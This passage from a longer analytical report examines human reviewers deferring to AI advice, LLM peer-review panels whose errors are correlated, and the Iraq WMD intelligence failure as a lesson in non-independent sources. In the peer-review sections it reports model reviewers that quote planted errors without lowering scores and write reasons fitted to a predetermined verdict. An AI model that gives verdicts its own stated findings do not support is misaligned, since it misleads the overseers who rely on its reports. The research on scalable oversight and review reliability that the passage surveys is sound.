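Reading less carefully after a model's approval can be a sensible use of time. In the worked example, one draft in five is flawed before the verifier sees it and about one in 13 afterwards, so a careful reader who sees only approved drafts finds far fewer flaws per hour. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) that people checking facts put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Less careful reading becomes a problem when the pipeline still counts the person's approval as a full reading.

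### When accuracy rises too

Advice from a model that is better at the task than the person usually improves the result. In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle experiment, for example, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without raising their confidence.

The team then gave harder puzzles to 100 people in five groups. The AI was right on six of every ten puzzles. People without AI solved 24.6% of them, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. In the groups for which the study reports rates by type of support, people gave the AI's answer 76% to 84% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer only 16% to 38% of the time.

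People who solve a quarter of the puzzles alone could hardly have corrected many more of the AI's errors, so the low rate of correction may not be due to automation bias. This ambiguity matters for scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily check by themselves. A reviewer who passes a flawed proof may have deferred to the model or may have been unable to find the flaw. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs a group that judges the same flawed items without seeing the model's verdict.

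The best support depended on the task. On law-school logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw a model-written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, above the AI's own 60%. With explanations, people followed the AI in 89% of the cases where it was right and corrected it in 48% of the cases where it was wrong, so more than half of its errors remained. Explanations may have helped here and not with the visual puzzles because readers can check a written argument step by step.

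A model's stated confidence can also help people decide when to follow its recommendations, if it is calibrated. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave logic puzzles to 184 people. Well-calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by 2%. Poor calibration causes errors in both directions, because people tended to accept wrong recommendations that came with high confidence and to reject correct ones that came with low confidence.

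The system can also use the score to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. Cohen and colleagues tried a rule that takes the AI's answer when its two most likely options are far apart in probability, and the person's otherwise. On the hard puzzles, this would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the same probabilities and made their own decisions. The team calculated the rule's accuracy afterwards from existing answers, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

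Both results favor showing calibrated confidence, but the income-prediction experiment suggests a drawback, since people's own confidence drifts toward the confidence the model displays. A pipeline that uses a person's confidence as evidence should therefore record it before showing the model's, and should probably check occasionally that the person's confidence still matches their accuracy.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

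Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which nobody has to weigh a model's advice. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their shared verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

On a question with two possible answers, the tree gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but it saves the second person's time when the first person and the AI agree.

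The study used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers combined people's unaided judgments in every possible pairing to calculate how accurate the tree would have been, then compared that with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled estimate.

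Its advantage came from the roughly one case in three where the person and the AI disagreed.

| When the person and the AI disagree | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Person with AI advice ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker is right | 71% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using much of the good advice. The tiebreakers had no first answer to defend, and they sided with the AI far more often. The tree was about 10 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, so with a weaker AI it could be less accurate than advised people.

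This stubbornness seems to contradict the film experiments, in which people gave up correct answers for wrong advice. The results may differ because of how much people knew and whether they had already committed to an answer. Dermatologists who have made a diagnosis have expertise and an answer of their own, while most people have no firm view about details like the color of an animated turtle. The same person could well be too stubborn on familiar work and too trusting on unfamiliar work.

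Explaining the AI's advice didn't generally close the gap. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions with explanations, and the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker's accuracy was close to chance. The tree helped the least accurate third of people most, by 8 points, and the most accurate third by 1.9. Because the second person sees only the disputed cases, Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the strongest and most expensive reviewers.

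The comparison slightly favors the tree, which uses a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, whereas the advised people worked alone. Some of the gain could come from the extra labor rather than from independence. A fairer test would also give advised people a second opinion on disputed cases. The participants also didn't know their answers would become part of a tree. In a real pipeline, the first person would know that an AI was judging the same case and might take less care.

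### What independent agreement was worth

The pooled figures also give a rough estimate of how often a person and an AI are right when they agree independently. The AI was right in 77% of cases. The person disagreed with a correct AI answer in 21% of all cases and with an incorrect one in 13% of all cases. On yes-or-no questions, these three figures are enough to calculate the rest.

| Share of all cases | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
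|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56% | 13% | 69% |
| Person wrong | 21% | 10% | 31% |
| Total | 77% | 23% | 100% |

The human reviewer and the model agreed in 66% of cases and were both right in 56%, so they were right about 85% of the time when they agreed. If their errors had been independent, both would have been right in 53% of cases (0.69 × 0.77) and both wrong in 7% (0.31 × 0.23), so they would have been right about 88% of the time when they agreed.

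Berger and colleagues don't report this gap. It is calculated from rounded numbers, so it could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4 points. The figures also average over ten quite different tasks, so some of the gap may come from shared difficulty. But the same method gives a similar result for the income-prediction study, assuming that people who received advice were as accurate alone as participants in general. When the first answers of people who received advice matched the AI's, those answers were right about 82% of the time, compared with the 88% expected under independence.

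People and AI systems share mistakes even when neither sees the other's verdict. In the table, people were wrong in 27% of the cases that the AI got right and 43% of those it got wrong. The implied correlation between their errors is about 0.15, well below the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine model judges. By the effective-number formula, a person and an AI count as about 1.7 independent reviewers, and two of Kohli's model judges count as about 1.4. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and several of the AI systems in the table were simple classifiers or image models from years ago. It still suggests that a person who judges without seeing a model's verdict adds more to that verdict than a second model does.

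The remaining third of cases deserve much less confidence. The pooled results imply that the tree was right about 77% of the time overall, so its tie-broken verdicts were right only about 62% of the time. A pipeline that used the tree should report about 85% confidence for agreed cases and 62% for disputed ones.

The AI alone was also right 77% of the time. On average, then, the people in the tree added no accuracy to the AI's own verdicts, although the tree did beat the AI in some of the datasets. If *h* is each person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

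*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*,

which comes to about 81% for these figures. Shared errors wiped out nearly all of the expected gain over the AI. There may still be good reasons to keep people involved, since a person can be legally responsible for a decision and an AI can't. But where the AI is clearly more accurate than the people available, their main contribution may be to separate the safer verdicts from the doubtful ones.

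The person and the AI made the same mistake in about 10% of cases. The tree accepts those verdicts without showing them to the second person, so a pipeline can find these errors only by also checking some of the cases on which everyone agreed.

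## Evidence from scientific peer review

Peer review at a large machine-learning conference combines most of the arrangements described so far, including a panel, a discussion and a handoff. Several reviewers separately critique and score each paper. The authors reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers) recommends accepting or rejecting it. Some conferences publish the reviews and scores, so researchers can replace people with models at each stage and compare the results. The drawback is that there is no agreed test of whether a paper deserved to be accepted.

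### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions on papers depend on who reviews them. In 2014, program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

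Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. An accepted paper has the backing of several reviewers and an area chair, but an equally qualified group would have rejected it about half the time.

The disagreement also sets a minimum error rate. If each paper has a right decision, one committee is wrong whenever the two disagree, so the average committee was wrong on at least 13% of papers in 2014 and 11.5% in 2021. The true rates could be much higher, because mistakes that both committees made don't show up as disagreements.

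In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but there was some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if the conclusion is right, a low score from human reviewers deserves more trust than a high one.

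### Discussion among human reviewers

*Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which four panels of experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers scored the same pool of grant applications. After discussion, reviewers agreed more with others in their own panel, but the panels agreed less with each other. If discussion had moved reviewers toward a correct score, the panels' scores should have moved closer together too.

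An observer at one meeting would have seen a consensus forming, but not that other panels were settling on different scores. Pier and colleagues attribute an important part of the variation to remarks about scoring, as when one reviewer tells another that a score doesn't fit the comments. Such remarks may lead each panel to use the scale in its own way, so part of the gap between panels could reflect differences in how they used the scale rather than in how they judged merit. The sample of four panels is also very small.

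In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first. Their trial covered roughly 1,500 papers at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They tried to have the most positive reviewer open the discussion for one group of papers and the most negative reviewer open it for the other. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the first group should have had more acceptances, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference.

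This result is evidence against the simple account in which one early opinion sways every reviewer. The most likely explanation is that every reviewer had already read the paper, written a review and submitted a score, whereas the third reviewer in the cascade model has weak evidence and hasn't recorded a verdict. But the trial tested only whether the order of speakers matters. Reviewers may still converge on the majority view whoever speaks first, so the result doesn't contradict the one from the grant panels.

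### Eight models on the committee

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested models at every stage of the process, using 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and the human judgments on record. Their panels had up to eight model reviewers from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely.

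Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

These two results are consistent. Suppose that one model's score is as accurate as one person's, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for the variance of an average, eight models match 2.4 to 3.0 people if the correlation between the models' errors is between 0.31 and 0.40, three to four times the correlation assumed for people. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, though on a very different task. If the models' correlation is 0.35, even an unlimited number of models would match only 3.6 people.

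The panel's eight reviews combined also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Eight independent reviewers who each found 30% of the weaknesses would together miss only 6%, so either each model found very few of them or the models tended to overlook the same ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human and model reviews of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a third large conference. Models more often cited insufficient comparisons with earlier methods, while people more often cited computing costs, which may be one kind of weakness that models overlook.

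An extra human reviewer would miss many of these points too. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that the main measure of omissions gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed.

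### From the first review to the decision

Wei and colleagues found that the model reviewers' judgments shifted together through rebuttal, discussion and decision, and their shared errors persisted. After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings became more alike but no closer to the human ratings. Human grant reviewers had behaved in much the same way, except that they brought more varied opinions to the meeting.

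In the last stage, nine models acted as area chairs. According to Newsroom America, all nine reached the opposite decision from the conference on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the original human reviews. All nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected when they were given the AI reviews, but most rejected it when given the human reviews.

Part of the gap between 5.8% and 11.2% comes from how the comparison was set up. The real area chair had read the original human reviews, so those reviews helped shape the decision that the models were supposed to match. A fairer test would give the models human reviews from a second committee, like the ones NeurIPS assembled.

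Wei and colleagues then tried six remedies, including diversifying the models, highlighting weaknesses that the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Both conditions matter because it is easy to make reviewers disagree more without improving their reviews.

Shared errors among reviewers may explain why these three fell short, though other explanations are possible. The panel already used eight model families, so there was little variety left to add. If every reviewer learns of the same missed weakness, their scores will tend to move in the same direction. A model that disagrees because it was told not to conform may only add noise, since it has no new information about the paper.

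### Agreement with people is not truth

The main limitation of this study is that it treats human judgments as the standard. If a second committee would have reversed 23% of the decisions, the conference may have been wrong in some of the cases where nine models disagreed with its decision.

The error correlation has the same problem. If all eight models lowered their scores because of a real mistake that the human reviewers missed, the analysis would count the lower scores as a shared error, just as it would count correct answers as errors if the answer key were wrong.

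Some evidence suggests that model reviews are better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews by well-paid experts, chosen because editors and authors had judged them unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the two could construct. The bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of the judges was ChatGPT, which may rate reviews like its own more highly. Former editors also chose between the reviews, but Li doubts they had read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth.

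Li also describes two surveys of authors with conflicting results. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In the other, which covered about 23,000 papers at the AAAI-26 conference, authors preferred the AI review in more categories, but named weak big-picture judgment, nitpicking and excessive length as its worst faults. In any case, King and Worthington's result is compatible with that of Wei and colleagues, because a model can write better reviews than most people even if adding seven more models helps little.

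In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues provide evidence of shared error that doesn't depend on human opinion. They had a language model rewrite papers and found that this could significantly raise the scores from AI reviewers, even though rewriting the text doesn't improve the research behind it. Clearer writing may deserve some credit, but reviewers who share a preference for a certain style will all favor papers written in that style.

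### Errors with a known answer

Researchers can plant errors in a paper, called seeded errors, to check reviewers against known flaws, which ordinary peer review doesn't allow. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to insert 713 errors into papers accepted at ICML 2025, each meant to invalidate a central claim, and filtered out trivial edits. Five models then listed the passages they judged most likely to contain an error.

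| Model | Error among first 3 passages | Error among first 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The models' task was specifically to find errors, which should have made it easier than ordinary reviewing. If the five models each flagged ten passages and missed errors independently, together they would find about 81% of the errors. If they all found the same errors, the total would stay near 39%. Either way, someone would have to check up to 50 passages per paper.

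These models are more than a year old, and newer systems can do better. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) reports high detection of planted contradictions with a system that works through the manuscript in detail before writing a review, and attributes this to both the design and the underlying model. Detection still depends heavily on the choice of model. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. Four current models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

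An average detection rate also doesn't show which kinds of error reviewers miss. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, placed 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, each contradicting something else in the same paper. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Adding a sentence that told them to cross-check numbers, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. The table shows some results for ordinary reviews of the text without figures.

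| Type of error | Qwen2.5-VL | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 28% | 67% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 1% | 36% |
| Trend stated in reverse | 0% | 0% |

Pixtral provides nearly all the protection against numerical errors, so adding it to Qwen would help a great deal. Using two reviewers provides no protection against reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, which may have favored it, although a human check of 63 judgments showed 92% agreement.

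When given the figures, the models found fewer errors but gave higher scores, by up to 0.9 points out of 10 for Qwen. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described figures. An editor who read those reviews would reasonably assume that someone had checked the figures.

### Finding a flaw and acting on it

Detecting an error is useful only if it changes the verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) altered five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten model reviews quoted at least one of the false numbers, but scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. The paper concludes that the models noticed the errors and failed to mark the papers down for them. The models may have noticed fewer errors than this suggests, because the count includes numbers quoted in a review's summary, and a model can repeat a false number without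 realizing that it is false. In either case, the area chair receives a score that hardly reflects the errors.

Scores can be uninformative because they are too high or too low. Scoring the text of papers, Alharbi's two models gave every group an average of 7.0 to 7.2, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. In Hamroun's study, one of the four models recommended major revision or rejection for all 200 published articles, and another did so for only 17.5%. A reviewer that gives the same verdict to strong and weak papers has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its verdict shouldn't change anyone's confidence.

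Better instructions can bring a model's scores closer to human scores while barely improving how it ranks papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites an experiment in which adding guidance for area chairs to the prompt reduced the average gap between model and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20. The rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

A review's verdict may not come from the reasons it gives. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a summary, a critique and suggestions before deciding on a paper. These steps were fairly consistent with each other but didn't consistently support the final decision. In another experiment cited in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, giving a model a score in advance changed the evidence it presented in its review. A later reviewer who sees a verdict and matching reasons may therefore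 be seeing one judgment and a justification written to fit it.

Alharbi gave an AI editor at the end of the review chain each full manuscript and a pair of reviews, and its decisions matched the conference's in 60.6% of cases. A rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6 matched them equally often. That rule would accept almost everything, since the average score was above 7 even for papers that people had clearly rejected. The editor could have overruled the reviewers based on the manuscript, but it added a second approval without improving accuracy.

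Studies that plant errors in papers measure reviewers' detection rates more reliably than their false alarm rates, because false alarms are harder to judge. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models for both measurements. When the judges decided whether a review had found a listed error, their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. When they decided whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.58.

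Mathematics avoids part of this difficulty, since anyone can check a counterexample, whoever found it. Gehrunger's post for Proofs and Prompts, *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), reports that 5.95% of 656 preprints from before August 2026 had a counterexample serious enough to require reworking a central claim. For 137 preprints from August and September, the figure was 1.46%, or two papers. Gehrunger says many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain part of the fall. But if authors and later checkers use similar models, failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence that a paper is correct than it used to be, because the authors will already have removed the errors those models can find.

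### People who review with the same models

Human reviewers now often use models, so they may be losing some of the independence that made them useful. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, which had more than 24,000 papers. Some reviewers could use models for limited help, and others could not use them at all. The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when models were allowed.

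That result is reassuring, but the comparison is weakened because some reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using a model admitted to using one, and 36.5% of those with permission reported a use that the rules forbade. Average scores and confidence could also stay the same while reviews of the same paper become more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found signs of this in both the criticisms and the wording of reviews. However, it relied on a model to identify and group the criticisms, and it doesn't establish that AI use caused the change.

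*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests that it can be better to give an AI report to only one of two reviewers, since two who read the same report may repeat its errors and share its blind spots. The editor then gets the AI's findings and still has one opinion formed without them. This works only if the other reviewer doesn't privately ask a model for the same report, and the ICML survey suggests many would.

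## Evidence from intelligence analysis

Later events sometimes show whether an intelligence judgment was right, which rarely happens with a decision to accept a paper in peer review. In October 2002, US agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no significant stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive the nuclear program.

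The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) both traced the claims back to their sources. The investigators already knew the estimate was wrong, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were, although the Senate staff tried to set postwar discoveries aside while they read. Neither report found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

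### How one source came to look like several

Most of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making these weapons in mobile factories. That service passed its notes to Defense HUMINT, a US military service that collects information from people. Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001.

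| Step | What the next reader received | What the next reader could no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign service questions Curveball | Translated notes | How he behaved, and how he answered follow-up questions |
| Defense HUMINT circulates the notes | Almost 100 official reports | That Defense HUMINT had made no attempt to check him |
| CIA analysts assess the reports | A source "deemed credible" | That "credible" meant only that his story was technically plausible |
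| The agencies write the estimate | A judgment attributed to multiple sources | That nearly all the reports came from one man |
| Secretary of State Colin Powell addresses the UN | Claims based on the same sources | That some CIA officers seriously doubted Curveball |

Besides Curveball, three people had each supplied one report on mobile facilities. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The report also described research laboratories rather than the production units Curveball described.

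Suppose a source of this kind triples the odds that a claim is true. Starting from even odds, one source would justify 75% confidence, and four independent sources would justify about 99%. Splitting one source's story into 100 reports would add little to the 75%. Readers often couldn't tell whether they had one source or several, because CIA reports didn't show whether a series came from the same person. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the President's daily briefing, where frequent articles on a topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all relied on one source.

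The agencies' language also grew firmer. In December 2000, they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they couldn't confirm it. In September 2002, the CIA's director told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. A month later, the estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

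Analysts looked for corroboration of Curveball's account. Satellite images showed buildings where he said they were, and US contractors confirmed that his design would work. But a liar who knew the sites and some engineering could have passed both tests, so they were weak evidence that the weapons existed. The images showed no mobile factories. At one site they showed a wall across the path that the trailers supposedly used, and analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool satellites.

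Several people also relied on checks that nobody had made. Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and left it to the analysts to validate Curveball, but they could only check his account, not his reliability as a source. In the fall of 2002, a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", assuming that the agencies had other evidence.

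The problem nearly came to light at a CIA meeting that December, when one officer argued that nobody had vetted Curveball adequately and an analyst defended his reports as detailed and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting knew that without Curveball the biological case rested on one other human source, "but not much more", yet the official's summary played down the doubts. The division chief later said he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director before Powell's speech, but neither recalled a warning. The commission couldn't settle that dispute, but concluded that the criticism had become milder in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

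The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and travel records showed that he had been abroad when he claimed to have witnessed an accident at a weapons site.

### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

The chemical weapons judgment had no single source like Curveball. It grew through what the Senate committee called "layering", the loss of doubt from one assessment to the next. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence traced one such chain:

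1. **The truck.** In spring 2002, satellite images showed a tanker truck at an ammunition depot. Analysts associated it with chemical weapons, but Iraqi troops could also have used it for fire safety.
2. **The movement.** Cargo trucks came and went, so analysts judged that Iraq might be moving chemical munitions.
3. **The production.** If Iraq was moving chemical munitions, they reasoned, it must have made the agents to fill them. The estimate therefore stated that production had resumed.
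4. **The stockpile.** Analysts had previously put Iraq's stock at 100 metric tons or less. They now put it at 100 to 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year".

A reader who saw only the last step couldn't tell how much depended on the truck. If each of the three inferences leading to renewed production had a 70% chance of being right, given the one before, the chance that all three were right would have been 34%. The agencies also had seven reports from other sources that production had resumed, but analysts considered them unreliable and didn't base the judgment on them.

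Some of the apparent increase in movement may have come from taking more photographs. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and the analysts didn't know how much it had increased. A later review by the agency that analyzes satellite images concluded that the trucks were probably doing routine work with conventional munitions.

Confidence also spread from biological to chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that the team had been moving toward the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons program. Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed that, because a country hiding one program would probably hide the other. The two judgments then looked like separate signs that Iraq was rearming, although both depended partly on Curveball.

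In the main text of the 2002 estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, and a footnote explained the 500-ton figure. The key judgments at the front, which busy officials were most likely to read, referred to neither caveat. In 2000, analysts had written "We believe that Iraq has chemical agent", but the 2002 key judgments left out "we believe" and so presented a judgment as a fact.

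### Groupthink or a shared assumption?

The Senate committee blamed much of the failure on "group think". The psychologist Irving Janis had introduced the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to explain foreign-policy disasters. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value unanimity so much that they suppress their doubts, especially if the group is under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who reveals a preference early. Each member then mistakes the others' silence for agreement.

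The committee saw several of Janis's symptoms of groupthink in the agencies. Analysts considered few alternatives and explained away contrary evidence, and nobody used the existing procedures for challenging assumptions. Contractors provided an apparent outside check on the CIA's belief that certain aluminum tubes were for enriching uranium, but they worked for a single day and used only information the CIA supplied. The agencies also wrote the estimate in less than three weeks and didn't send it to outside experts. A senior official defended that decision by saying outsiders would have been an "amen chorus".

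Experimental support for Janis's theory of groupthink is weak. Much of the evidence comes from case studies of decisions already known to have gone badly, which makes it hard to tell whether successful groups behave differently. In an early laboratory test, Flowers (1977) found that groups proposed more solutions under a leader who encouraged discussion, as Janis would have predicted. Cohesion is also central to the theory, but close-knit groups did no worse than others.

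The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq failure for the CIA, argued that groupthink doesn't explain it well. Janis described groupthink in small groups whose members want to preserve good relations, but many agencies and several countries shared the belief that Iraq had weapons, and the people involved often argued openly. Both sides described the December meeting about Curveball as heated, and the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force recorded dissents on other parts of the estimate.

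A shared assumption fits the evidence better. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991, so analysts reasonably suspected that it was hiding weapons again. The WMD Commission didn't fault them for that initial suspicion, but concluded that it had hardened into a presumption. The problem, it said, was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

The assumption also shaped the evidence that reached the analysts. Officers who gathered intelligence had instructions to find out where the weapons were, not whether they existed. They tended to dismiss sources who denied that Iraq had any, so additional reports were less independent than they looked.

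Analysts then treated the absence of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. But if finding a weapon would have made them more confident that Iraq was armed, finding nothing should have made them less confident, even if only slightly.

Pressure to conform and shared assumptions call for different remedies. If reviewers hide their doubts, a pipeline can collect their verdicts privately and have the leader speak last. If they all hold the same mistaken belief, collecting verdicts privately will only record the same mistake several times. They need new evidence, or someone with a reason to test the opposite belief. Comparing verdicts from before and after a discussion can help tell the two problems apart, because the discussion can't have caused agreement that existed before it.

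Honest mistakes and pressure can occur together. According to CIA analysts, managers were slow to abandon Curveball's claims after the war, partly because they worried about how doing so would look to the agency's leaders. That seems more like pressure than an honest mistake.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

The Iraq inquiries were held because the estimate failed, so they can't show how often intelligence judgments are wrong. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. Each forecast had a numerical probability, such as a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts then determined what had happened.

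The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their AUROC was 0.940, and their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the average frequency of the events. They accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, while the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock accounted for about 20%. The two studies used different questions, so part of that gap may come from differences in how hard the questions were.

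The analysts were underconfident by 7.6 percentage points on average. Events happened more often than forecast when the analysts had called them likely, and less often when they had called them unlikely. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so their underconfidence wasn't just a result of staying near 50% to be safe.

Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, with an AUROC of 0.951 compared with 0.909. On harder questions, analysts discriminated less well and were more underconfident, with a median underconfidence of 10.6 points compared with 4.4 on easier questions. They were also more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts try to be informative without overstating, and become more careful when a mistake would have worse consequences.

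Another, simpler explanation, which the researchers pointed out in Policy Options, is that people who are nearly always right have little room for overconfidence. With 94% accuracy, average confidence can be at most 6 points too high, but it can be much more than 6 points too low.

The unit could have corrected most of the error afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used the extremizing formula that Baron and colleagues applied to crowd forecasts, with a multiplier of 2.2. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 points to 4.2. A simpler version, which replaced each forecast with another value on the unit's own scale, reduced it to 4.6. But the simpler version turned every 90% into 100%, which treats those events as certain. The researchers also chose the correction using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement.

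Some forecasts were too vague to score. About 20% of the numerical ones had ambiguous outcomes, and about 16% of all forecasts used words such as "could" without a number. Including either group under cautious assumptions raised the Brier score only to 0.090 or 0.097. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found good discrimination and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". Easy topics didn't appear to be the main reason for these results.

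These results show that an organization can produce judgments for others to use without being overconfident. They cover only published forecasts, not earlier drafts, so they don't show that review caused the caution. A good average score can also hide a serious shared error. If 15 of the 1,514 forecasts had depended on the same false assumption, they would have made up only 1% of the total and barely changed the score.

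These forecasts also concerned events whose outcomes mostly became clear within about a year, while the Iraq analysts were judging hidden facts and received little feedback before the invasion.

### Remedies and their tests

One remedy is to standardize how analysts express doubt, because readers can misread vague phrases. *Value of Precision* (2017) describes how US military advisers put a plan's chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favorable.

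Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US adopted in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets analytic standards, including a scale that assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55% to 80%). The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, and analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. An analyst could write that Iraq probably had mobile weapons factories, then explain separately that confidence was low because the judgment relied on one man whom US officers couldn't question.

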